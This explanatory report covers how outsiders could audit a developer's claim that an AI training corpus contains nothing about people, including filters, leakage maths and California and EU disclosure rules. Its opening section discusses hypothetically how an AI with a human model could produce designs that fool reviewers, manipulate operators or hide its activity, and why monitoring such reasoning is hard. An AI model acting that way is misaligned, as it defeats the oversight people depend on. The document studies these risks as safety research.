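# Auditing the claim that a training corpus contains no human-related content

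## Why a developer would claim that a corpus contains nothing about people

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text from an enormous number of examples. Those examples make up its corpus, which is all the data a developer trains the model on, at every stage. The largest models' corpora contain billions of documents, many of them web pages full of people's arguments, diaries, jokes and complaints. A model that learns to predict such pages learns a good deal about the people who wrote them.

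Some AI safety researchers regard knowledge about people as a hazard. They have proposed systems that would learn only from material such as mathematics, physics or simulated worlds, and so would never acquire a human model, meaning anything learned that lets a system predict or imitate human thought, preference or behaviour. A developer who built such a system would have to make an exclusion claim, a statement that the corpus does not contain a named kind of content. Here, the excluded material is human-related content, which would teach a model about people. In an audit, someone outside the company tries to find out whether the claim is true.

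### The argument against human models

The argument comes mainly from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities about as broad as a person's.

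Suppose a developer has built an AGI and wants it to design the mass transit system for a new city. The developer is not sure that the AGI is safe, so it first runs the AGI in isolation on data from made-up cities, each stranger than the last. The designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics and arguments. The developer must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far people can trust a design that looks good depends a good deal on whether the system that produced it models people. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan that looks good after an hour's reading. A human model captures those procedures, so a system that has one can produce designs suited to winning approval. If a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than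 a good design, the judges should expect to be fooled. When a system knows about transit but nothing about the people judging its transit designs, a design's looking good is stronger evidence that it is good.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and human review passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a design that has passed is good is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system models its reviewers well enough that 60% of its bad designs pass, that probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The same review is now much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence between the system's output and the audit of that output, and compare it to a student who revises from past exam papers instead of the course material.

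Avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely, because developers who reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again are also slowly selecting for designs that pass their inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is weaker, because it happens once per round of debugging rather than continually inside the system.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies the point to institutions. An independent testing body could build simulated people from precise human models and use them to test powerful systems before release. This works only while the body keeps its models private, because companies that had them could tune a system to pass the tests.

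The second reason for caution is manipulation. A system could break into a secure network, hide its activity or persuade its operators far more easily if it had a good psychological model of them, because it could predict which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant say that, among possible designs, those that model people are close to those that manipulate them.

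Another worry is bugs. A programmer might get the sign of an objective wrong, so that the system pursues the opposite of what its developer intended. If the objective is puzzle solving, this would probably produce a useless machine, but the result could be very bad if the objective refers to what people value. On this view, the worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a system without it is less likely to cause them by accident.

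All of this reasoning rests on thought experiments. Kumar and Garrabrant measured nothing, and they say that their arguments are not meant to be decisive. They conclude that if human modelling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all, and that a developer should settle the question early. That is why developers tend to claim that a corpus contains nothing about people, rather than less than usual.

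*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a similar filter, which would remove every AI-written text from a corpus in the hope that the model will learn never to predict the output of an AI. If any such text remains, that rule no longer fits the training data, and the model is very unlikely to learn it. Leftover human-related content probably matters less, since a model would learn little about people in general from one biography, but nobody has established how much is too much.

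### The oversight objection

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a debate on this question between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Shah's main objection is that a developer who rules out human models also rules out human oversight of the system's reasoning. People can train a system on results alone, rewarding it when a proof checks or a simulated bridge stands. They can also look at how the system reached its result and reward reasoning they approve of, which Shah thinks could make it much safer. But a system trained this second way will pick up information about the people who train it, because it has to satisfy them.

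Garrabrant accepted that the trade-off exists, but replied that the two paths carry different kinds of risk and that few people were working on the one without human models. A system that nobody guides may reach its answers by some alien process, while one that people guide is hard to monitor, for a reason he had come to think more important than anything in the 2019 essay. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of effort, observers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of their telling whether a system that thinks about people is doing so to manipulate them or for legitimate reasons. Someone could at least enforce a ban on all thought about people.

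Shah was not persuaded to change course. He thought it much less likely that any workable plan would use very little human modelling, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He also doubted that the protection would last, because a system far more intelligent than people would have reason to study the world if it sought resources, and would then learn about people.

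The disagreement depends largely on how well people will be able to read a system's reasoning, and neither man had evidence that could settle it. The objection still matters in practice because feedback on reasoning is training data. If a developer claims that its corpus contains nothing about people and also says that human reviewers shaped how the model thinks, an auditor should not accept both statements.

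### Why the claim concerns the data

A developer might make a claim about the corpus rather than the finished model because an auditor can check the corpus without relying on how the model behaves under test. The corpus is finite and existed before the model did. Tests of whether the finished model knows about people cover only the questions that someone thought to ask, and a system with a good model of people is the one best placed to conceal that knowledge.

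### The training pipeline, and where people get in

Developers build a corpus in a series of steps, and a claim that it excludes certain content has to be true after the last one. The order varies, and some developers publish more about their process than others, but the usual sequence is as follows.

The developer collects web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code, and text written by other models. Most content about people enters the corpus at this stage. Choosing technical sources excludes less of it than one might expect, because papers have acknowledgements and code has comments in which programmers complain about their colleagues.

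Machine-generated text can also contain content about people. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a "fully synthetic" corpus grounded in encyclopedias, which are full of biography and history. For *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), a language model rewrote real research papers into training documents, and a manifest records which model wrote each one. That record is useful provenance (where data came from and what was done to it), but a model that learned from human text can put people into a document about anything.

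The best candidates for a corpus with nothing about people are those generated by simple rules. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) trains a model first on artificial grammars, protein sequences, music and cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change state by a fixed rule. The music, however, is something people make.

Text extraction software strips the menus, advertisements and formatting from each page and keeps what looks like the main text. It may also mistakenly keep material that nobody chose, such as the author's biography and reader comments on a page that explains a theorem.

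The filter is the set of word lists, rules and classifiers used to remove documents from the pool. The documents that remain are the kept set, and any content in them that should have been excluded is leakage. Existing filters have narrower targets than "people". *Safety Pretraining* (2025) prints long lists of phrases for harmful topics, such as "ballot stuffing" and "buffer overflow". Such lists are less suited to finding mentions of people, which appear in all kinds of sentences and lack the distinctive vocabulary of fraud or hacking.

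*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual and other unsuitable material, and scrubbing of sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data. An auditor should not mistake this scrubbing for the removal of all content about people, because a model can still learn a great deal about divorce from a divorce memoir with every name and telephone number taken out.

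**Removal of duplicates.** The developer deletes repeated and nearly repeated passages. Beam's developers did this to make the model less likely to memorise text. If the technical documents contain more repetition than the rest of the corpus, deleting the copies raises the share of leakage in what is left.

When mixing sources, the developer decides how much of each the model will see, and may show it some sources several times. A small collection with a high weight can affect the model more than its size suggests. Mixing can also reintroduce human-related content if someone adds a collection that never went through the filter.

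A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The developer builds the tokeniser's vocabulary from a sample of text. If the tokeniser comes from an ordinary language model, its vocabulary reflects human writing and includes common first names. The vocabulary contains far less information about people than whole documents do, but a developer making a strict claim would have to mention it.

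During pretraining, the model reads the tokens and adjusts itself to predict each next one. This stage need not add new content, but developers often split it into phases with different data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests data generated by simple algorithms as a complement to ordinary text. A developer who used such data in the first phase could truthfully say that phase contained nothing about people, even if the next phase trained the model on content about people.

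In later training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, usually with examples of requests and good replies, and rewards it for answers that score well. Human-related content is hardest to avoid at this stage, because the requests come from people and the scores often reflect what people like. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is an accurate predictor of whether people will approve of an outcome, and developers who train on human ratings commonly build such a predictor as a tool.

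Later in Beam's training, its developers trained two "teacher" models, one of them on data about the principles Beam should follow, and merged what both had learned into the final model. With this design, a teacher can pass on knowledge of people that appears in none of the documents the final model was trained on, so the exclusion claim has to cover the teachers' data too.

Automatic scoring removes some of the human influence, because a program can check a proof or run a simulation without a person involved. But people still chose the problems, and their choices reveal something about them.

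### Who checks, and what they can see

The third party might be a regulator. Depending on the law, a regulator may be able to demand the data itself or only a written summary. It can often punish a false answer, but it may lack the staff or computers to search billions of documents.

A hired auditor usually has more access. It can examine the kept set, the filter's code and the training logs under a confidentiality agreement, and it can question the engineers. But the developer writes the contract and pays the auditor, so the auditor sees only what the developer has agreed to show. The developer can easily leave the unfiltered pool out of the agreement, and without that pool nobody can tell what share of the human-related content the filter caught.

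Academics mostly work from outside the developer's organization. If the developer has published its corpus, they can search all of it and repeat one another's searches, which no confidential audit allows. If the developer has published only the model, they can study its answers and perhaps its internal workings. If it has published neither, they have only the developer's documents and a paid account like anyone else's.

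A rival company has about as much access as the academics do. It has long experience of how pipelines go wrong and a strong motive to find a fault, but an equally strong motive to exaggerate. Its suspicions are useful leads for someone with better access.

### Who has come near to making the claim

Some developers avoid human data for reasons that have little to do with safety. David Silver, who helped build DeepMind's game-playing systems, founded the London company Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that the company was worth $5 billion. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, Silver considers language models limited because they rest on human knowledge, and wants systems that learn chiefly by trial and error. That leaves room for some human data, so it is not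 a claim that the corpus contains none. Silver also plans agents that keep adapting to their surroundings for months or years. Such an agent has no finished corpus to audit.

Mini-Enedina, a much smaller system, comes closer. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* as a language model trained only on simulations of how loaded beams bend. It does well on beams and, by design, can do nothing else. An auditor could read the program that generated such a corpus, which is far easier than searching a web crawl. But Mini-Enedina has 37.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), while the general-purpose model that Leitão Filho and colleagues compare it with has 175 billion.

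No one seems to have published an audit of a "no human content" claim for a large model, perhaps because no large developer has seriously made that claim yet. The closest cases are corpora from which developers meant to exclude a language, a period of history, a dangerous topic or discussion of AI.

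## Turning the claim into something that can be tested

The claim that a corpus contains no human-related content is neither true nor false until the developer has settled what counts as human-related, what unit it is counting in, how much leakage it allows and which stages of training the claim covers. For example, an auditor might find a mathematical proof whose last line thanks a colleague called Maria for spotting a mistake. Without those definitions, the auditor cannot tell whether the proof makes the claim false.

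### The unit, the tolerance and the stages

Leakage can be counted in documents or in tokens. If a proof includes a thank-you of a dozen or so tokens, the whole proof is leakage under the first method, but only the thank-you is under the second. This choice can change the leakage rate, which is the share of the kept set that is leakage, by a factor of 100. Suppose the kept set has 1 billion documents averaging about 1,000 tokens each, and 10,000 of them contain something about people. The leakage rate in documents is 1 in 100,000. If each of the 10,000 is a paper with a 20-token acknowledgement, the rate in tokens is 1 in 5 million. If each is a biography of 100,000 tokens, the rate in tokens is about 1 in 1,000.

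Even short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase, which is one reason they filter single tokens rather than whole documents. A developer who counts documents should therefore say how much text about people makes a document human-related, and a developer who counts passages needs a rule for where a passage ends. For *Babbar26 main x genre* (2026), annotators marked the main content and the "noise" on 1,133 web pages, with separate guidance for each genre of page.

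The tolerance is the highest leakage rate at which the claim still counts as true. If it is zero, a single overlooked thank-you makes the claim false, and an auditor who reads only a sample can never confirm that the claim is true. Any other number needs a justification, and no experiment has yet provided one. The developer should publish its tolerance before the audit starts, so that it can't choose one to fit the result.

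A claim can be true of most of the training data and still leave out the stage that matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens, after removing most discussion of AI from both sets. They describe no such filter for the 2.15 million conversations they then used to train every version of the model. About 300,000 of those came from WildChat, a collection of real people's exchanges with chatbots. Tice and colleagues also repeated some of the documents they kept to replace those they removed, which brought 453.5 billion distinct tokens up to 500 billion. A developer that repeats documents should count a leaked document once for every time the model is trained on it.

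### A graded definition

The definition is harder to settle because "about people" can mean anything from a named person to a faint sign that a person wrote the text. The table below divides the possible definitions into grades. Each of the first four grades also excludes everything in the rows above it, while text about AI is a separate exclusion.

| Grade | What it covers | Example document |
|---|---|---|
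| Identifiable people | Text about particular people whom a reader could pick out | An obituary of a village schoolteacher that names her three children |
| Human thought, behaviour and society | Text about how people in general think, feel, act or organise themselves | A study of why shoppers buy the middle-priced of three wines, with nobody named |
| Persuasion and teaching | Text on any subject that its author shaped to convince or instruct people | A chemistry lesson that warns of a common mistake and offers a rhyme for remembering the right answer |
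| Traces of authors | Anything that reveals the habits or aims of the person who made it | A sorting program with the comment "don't touch this, it broke payroll twice" |
| AI systems | Text about artificial intelligence, real or fictional | A news report about a chatbot that gave bad legal advice |

Removing only easily recognised documents like the obituary achieves little, because the corpus could still include a library of anonymous psychology case studies.

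Descriptions of human thought and behaviour turn up under almost every subject, so a developer could not meet this grade by dropping a topic or two. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics, with no single topic for people. The closest is "Social Life", which covers family, friends and relationships, but crime, politics, religion and fashion belong to other topics.

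Material that persuades or teaches is even harder to find by topic. Wettig and colleagues put an educational page about mathematics under mathematics, so the chemistry lesson would go under science. But the lesson contains information about which mistakes people make and what changes their minds, which a system would need to win approval for a bad design. Format labels would help, and Wettig and colleagues have a second set of 24 labels for format, including tutorials and product pages.

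Every grade has borderline documents, such as a diagram of the liver, a bus timetable or a table of house prices, and the definition should list as many as possible. To remove medical knowledge from a corpus, Rathi and Radford wrote down what counted (symptoms, medical devices and human physiology, among other things) and what did not (cosmetic surgery, animal behaviour and everyday mentions of body parts). They based the list mostly on the topics in the medical tests they later gave the model. No test covers knowledge of people as a whole, so a developer who excludes people has to decide more of what to exclude without such a guide.

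No developer can fully meet the strictest grade with human-written data. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even tasks that seem unrelated to people leak a little information about the motives behind them. A puzzle reveals something about its designer, especially if the designer tuned it to resemble a problem that people care about. The steps that an author skips in a proof show what mathematicians find obvious. If a developer deletes a comment about payroll from a piece of code and replaces the variable names that the programmer chose with random letters, what remains may still be a program that calculates wages.

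A developer with human-written data would do better to limit its claim to persuasion and teaching. It could add a narrower promise about traces, for example that the corpus contains no code comments or acknowledgements, since an auditor can at least look for those.

Text about AI needs its own row because a developer may want a model to have no information about itself, regardless of what information it has about people. Tice and colleagues used a word list to remove general discussion of AI and stories of hostile non-human minds, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but they tried to keep basic knowledge about AI. A claim that the model has no information about what it is would need a wider definition, which would probably also have to cover text that AI systems wrote on other subjects.

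### Three ways to keep people out

To keep content out of a corpus, a developer can use only sources that cannot contain it, filter a general pool of documents, or accept only documents from before a certain date. How hard the audit is depends largely on which method the developer chose.

Chiang and Lee (2020), in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, tried several sources with no ordinary text in them: amino acid sequences of proteins written as letters, Java code without its comments, and artificial sequences generated by a short script. At each step, the script either wrote a random token and put a copy on a stack, or took the top token off the stack and wrote it again, so that the tokens paired up like nested brackets. Chiang and Lee trained a separate model of about 110 million parameters on each corpus, then trained every model further on eight English tasks.

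The average score was 0.54 for a model with no earlier training, 0.55 after proteins, 0.56 after Java and 0.66 after the artificial sequences. It was 0.67 after text in Kannada, a language of southern India, and 0.72 after English. Data with no meaning can therefore prepare a model for language nearly as well as a foreign language does, if it has the right structure. But all of these models later learned from English, so none of them is a system that never learned from human text.

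Even the script's output contained a trace of human data, because the script drew tokens at the frequencies of English words. When Chiang and Lee made every token equally likely, the average score fell only from 0.66 to 0.65, so a developer could probably remove this trace without lowering the score much.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) applies the idea to larger models, with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. Its data come from cellular automata whose rule is a small neural network. Here too, the models trained on the synthetic data first and ordinary text afterward. The synthetic data worked better than web text as a first stage, and it lowered the models' later perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by up to 6%.

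Generated data is the easiest for an outsider to check. The auditor reads the program, runs it again with the same settings and random seed, and compares the output with the corpus. Any information about people in the corpus must come from the program, its settings or the files it reads, such as a table of English word frequencies, because running the program cannot add facts about the world. The method fails if the generator is a language model trained on human text, since nobody can read such a model line by line.

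Collected data in a very narrow format is nearly as easy to check. A simple script can confirm that a file of protein sequences contains only the letters that stand for amino acids, and it would catch any names of submitting scientists that the developer had left in.

A date limit is easy to check when the dates are right, although a new edition of an old book may have a modern introduction. The limit can only exclude subjects that did not exist before it. Developers have used date limits to keep information about later events out of models, and a limit of 1940 would exclude nearly all discussion of real AI systems, though not *Frankenstein* or early plays about robots. No date limit would exclude writing about people, because people have written about one another for as long as writing has existed.

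That leaves filtering, which is the hardest to check because any document in the pool could contain anything. The developer of a large general-purpose model would probably need to use it, since no simple program can generate a replacement for the scientific literature.

### Getting annotators to agree

To check a filtered corpus, people have to read documents and label them. Two careful readers will often disagree about the same document unless they have a written guide. Wettig and colleagues developed their guide by trial and error. They drafted categories, had a large language model label sample pages, and revised whatever it had trouble applying. The model could not reliably distinguish comment sections from discussion forums, for instance, so they merged the two. They also gave it five worked examples of pages that could plausibly fit more than one label, each with an explanation of the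 right answer.

Wettig and colleagues have their model label a page that covers several topics by the most prominent one. This rule would ruin an exclusion audit, because the proof that ends with thanks to Maria would be labelled only as science. If the unit is the document, an auditor needs nearly the opposite rule, under which even a short passage about people can make the whole document human-related. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 23.6 billion web documents labelled by a small model, allows a second label when a document fits two. That would help, but a brief mention of people could still come third and get no label. Wettig and colleagues also cut each page off at 50,000 characters, which would exclude an author's biography at the end of a long book.

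To find out whether a guide works, two annotators label the same documents separately and the auditor compares their answers. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of documents on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every document and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

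Suppose two annotators read 100 documents from the pool. They agree that 40 are human-related and that 40 are not, and each flags 10 that the other passes. They agree on 80%, so p_o is 0.8. Each of them flagged half the documents, so by chance they would both flag 25% and both pass 25%, which makes p_e 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

With only 100 documents, this figure is rough, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.76. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which compares Wikipedia with the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, gives such intervals for a sample of 200 citations. It measures agreement between two human coders and between humans and a model. An auditor who wants a model to do most of the labelling should ask for both measurements of agreement.

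Percent agreement is most misleading in the kept set, where nearly every document should be clean. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 kept documents, agree that 2 are human-related and 990 are not, and each flag 4 that the other passes. They agree on 99.2% of the documents, but chance alone would give 98.8%, so kappa is only about 0.33.

If the tolerance is 1 in 100,000, the 8 disputed documents are a serious problem, because their share of the sample is 800 times the leakage rate the claim allows. Someone has to settle each dispute, and the auditor should then rewrite the guide to cover the disputed cases. Even a kappa of 1 would not prove the labels right, since two people with the same blind spot can agree on the same wrong labels.

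### How good the filter has to be

An example with invented numbers shows how accurate a filter must be to meet a strict tolerance. A developer has a pool of 4 billion documents, of which 2 billion are human-related under a definition that does not count authors' traces. The filter keeps 1 billion documents of about 1,000 tokens each, or about 1 trillion tokens. The developer sets a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 documents, so the kept set may contain at most 10,000 human-related documents.

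Recall is the share of the excluded content in the pool that a filter catches. This filter may miss 10,000 documents out of 2 billion, so it needs a recall of at least

1 − 10,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.999995, or 99.9995%.

The filter can miss at most one human-related document in 200,000. A filter with 99% recall would miss 20 million. If the kept set stayed the same size, those documents would make up 2% of it, which is 2,000 times the tolerance.

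The filter in the example also removes about half of the clean documents. It takes out 3 billion documents when only 2 billion are human-related. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are human-related, is about 67%. A developer might accept losing those clean documents, because a filter that removes every doubtful document misses fewer human-related ones.

The required recall is so high mainly because people are such a common subject. If the pool contains H documents that should be excluded, the filter keeps K documents and the tolerance is t, the recall must be at least 1 − tK/H, which rises as H grows. The requirement is much looser for a rare topic. *Essential-Web v1.0* puts mathematics at less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to build their corpora. At 0.5%, a pool of 4 billion documents would contain 20 million about mathematics.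 A developer who wanted to exclude them could keep nearly all the other 3.98 billion. The same tolerance would then allow 39,800 misses, so a recall of 99.8%, or about one miss in 500, would be enough.

For a topic that appears in one document in 10,000, the filter would need to catch only about 90% of the documents that mention it. Most existing filters for dangerous subjects target topics that appear far less often than people do, so success on one of them is weak evidence that the same methods would be good enough here.

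## What the documentation can and cannot show

Reading the developer's own documentation of the corpus is the easiest way to start checking a claim this strict, and it can end the audit early. If the documentation lists customers' chat logs as a source, for example, the claim is false. Documentation that doesn't mention people is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because a developer who never checked the corpus could publish the same form as a careful developer with a clean one.

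### Standard forms for describing a dataset

Several groups have created standard forms for describing datasets, mostly because of concerns about privacy, bias, copyright or security. An auditor may find any of these forms attached to the datasets that make up a corpus.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, published in its final version by Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2021, lists questions for the makers of a dataset to answer in prose. Some apply only to datasets that relate to people, and Gebru and colleagues recommend interpreting that condition broadly, so that it includes any text that people wrote. This is close to the strictest grade of exclusion, which covers the traces that authors leave. A developer who follows the advice can skip those questions only for data such as protein sequences or the output of a simple program.

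The makers also describe known errors and noise, explain how they cleaned the data, and state whether they kept the raw data and whether others can obtain the cleaning software. An auditor needs the raw data and the software to measure a filter's recall. But a datasheet has no set place for figures, and the makers could describe their cleaning only as "we removed unsuitable pages".

Data Cards, which Mahima Pushkarna, Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson of Google introduced in 2022, are more structured. The template has a section on transformations, where the makers can describe each cleaning step, compare the data before and after it, and note the remaining risks. The number of documents a filter removed would fit well there, but a team can leave the section blank.

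Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable metadata format. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files and their structure, with a checksum that helps a user confirm that a file has not changed. An extension for responsible AI adds fields for how the makers collected and processed the data and for any personal or sensitive information in it. Software can find the processing field, but the field contains free text, so a person has to read it and decide whether it describes a filter for human-related content.

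The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its provenance standards for firms that buy and exchange data. The supplier records who issued a dataset, where and when the data originated, how it was generated or collected, and which privacy tools the supplier applied. The supplier can also link to the records of the datasets from which this one came. Those links are the most useful part for an exclusion claim because they can show, for example, that a file labelled "physics problems" came from a student forum.

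SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a program, and both now cover datasets and AI models. Since version 3.0, SPDX has had a dataset profile with fields for size, noise, preprocessing and known bias. Another field records whether the data includes sensitive personal information, and the developer can answer yes, no or "no assertion". A "no" does not mean that the data has no human-related content, because a corpus can still describe people after personal details are removed. SPDX also lets a developer record which datasets it used to train a model, so an auditor can trace the model to its data.

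CycloneDX has a similar field for sensitive data. It can also include a model card, a short document that describes a model and has fields for performance figures with confidence intervals. These fields are meant for the model the developer is releasing, but a filter that uses a classifier is also a model, so the developer could give the filter its own card and record its recall there.

These forms are voluntary, and many developers skip them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The analysis found that only 44.2% of the models had a model card. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have therefore made some disclosure compulsory.

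### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the developer of a generative AI system to post documentation about its training data before making the system available to the public in the state. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* is a copy of the current text. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve items:

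- their sources or owners
- how they serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- the types of data points
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
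- when someone collected the data
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The item on personal information looks closest to an exclusion claim, but it uses the definition in California's consumer privacy law, which covers only information that relates to a particular consumer or household and excludes much publicly available information. A newspaper profile of a schoolteacher could fall outside this definition even though it names her, and a textbook on how people bargain certainly would. A developer could therefore truthfully answer "no" when asked whether a corpus full of such texts contains personal information.

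A "yes" is more informative because it rules out even the weakest grade of exclusion, which covers only identifiable people. But an auditor may get neither a "yes" nor a "no". According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their datasets *may* contain personal information. OpenAI added that it takes steps to reduce the amount, and Anthropic said that such information is "incidentally" present in data from the internet. Neither developer claims to exclude people, so the vagueness matters little in their case. If a developer who did make that claim used the same wording, that would be a reason to doubt the claim.

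A filter would normally appear only under the item on cleaning. A developer has to disclose that it cleaned the data and why, but it need not name the filter, give the threshold or count what the filter removed.

AB 2013 is stronger on later stages of training. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* defines "train" to include testing, validating and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples). A new version that materially changes what the system does, including through fine-tuning, requires new documentation. A developer therefore could not comply by describing a first stage with no human-related content and omitting the conversations it used afterward.

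However, the duty applies only to systems for public use. A company would not have to publish anything if it kept a system in-house to design bridges or transit networks, or if it built a system for defence and supplied it only to a federal entity. Some of the most likely uses for a system without human models could therefore be exempt.

### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires all providers of "general-purpose AI models" to publish a summary of the training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers all stages of training, "from pre-training to post-training". The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that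 were already on the market when the duty began. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An auditor can use several parts of the form to disprove a claim. The provider must tick "yes" or "no" for whether it trained the model on users' conversations with its AI systems, and for whether it used data from its other products. Under "other sources", it must describe any datasets that it paid people to label and any data that people generated for reinforcement learning. Any of these sources would be very hard to reconcile with a corpus that contains nothing about people. The provider must also name the AI models that produced its synthetic data. If one of them was trained on ordinary web text, the auditor has reason to check its output for content about people.

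The form is much less useful for confirming a claim, partly because it is coarse. For text, the provider chooses one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A developer with 1 trillion tokens could delete 99% of them and still tick the same box. The Commission does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources.

A provider has to name a publicly available dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. If a provider trains a model entirely on public text, and 2% of that text is a collection of memoirs, it can cover the collection in a general description of its smaller datasets without naming it. The memoirs alone would still put the corpus far over any strict tolerance for human-related content.

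The provider must list the top 10% of the internet domains it collected pages from itself, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The remaining domains can stay unnamed, and they probably include most personal blogs and family websites, since few of those are large.

The form's section on removing content covers only content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material. The Commission expressly leaves out "data selection practices". Text about people is legal, so a filter that removes it does not belong in that section. The filter might be visible in one other place, because a provider that uses only part of a large public dataset must indicate its "general approach" to choosing that part.

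When one company modifies another's model, its summary names the original model but covers only the data used for the modification. A developer could take a model trained on most of the public web, fine-tune it on geometry, and correctly publish a summary that lists only geometry as training data. The auditor has to follow the entry for "model dependencies" back to the first model in the chain. If that model predates August 2025, its summary may not exist yet.

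The Commission also states that the AI Office will supervise these summaries without checking whether specific content was used in training. A provider could be fined for a missing or badly completed summary, but a summary that passes review has not been compared with the corpus.

### What developers have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for European summaries through search engines, model pages, technical reports and companies' legal pages, starting with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They found none from these six companies. They found and assessed four summaries from smaller developers, along with a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not carry its title.

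The method breaks the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider's name and contact details are present. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, and more important checks carry more weight. Each check falls under one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score.

The four labelled summaries scored between 82.5% and 92.9% for transparency and between 71.1% and 97.1% for usefulness. The best summary was for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative. The Phi-4 document scored 33.3% for transparency and 24.5% for usefulness. Microsoft answered the template's question about the use of public data by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

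Five documents are a small sample. One person scored each summary and the other then checked the scoring, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had scored separately.

The larger difficulty for an exclusion claim is that the scores measure how well a provider filled in the form. Blankvoort and colleagues read the summaries and did not inspect the corpora, so a well-written but false summary could score highly even on "correctness". The scores also leave out any question that does not apply. Bria AI scored 100% for transparency on six of the template's seven parts, and Blankvoort and colleagues note that a developer who reports only licensed data has relatively little to disclose. A developer with a machine-generated corpus could likewise answer "no" to most of the questions and get a high score, even if the generator had been trained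 on novels.

The large developers began publishing summaries around the time enforcement started. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, covers the 39 summaries the group had found by 7 August. Most of the 38 it had graded got about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires such a list. Most said they used Common Crawl, the public web archive, without naming the version. Common Crawl periodically publishes new collections, so an auditor who doesn't know which one a developer used cannot reconstruct the pool.

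The research group also objected to wording such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content. An exclusion claim worded this way would be untestable, because it would be true whether or not the developer ran the filter.

By early December, AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, and the lab had graded 64 of them. The lab counted another 46 models that it believed needed a summary but had none. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI got above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to small and open developers, such as the French company Pleias, which got A+ for both. Detailed summaries are therefore feasible, though it is easier to be open about a corpus when its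 sources are already public.

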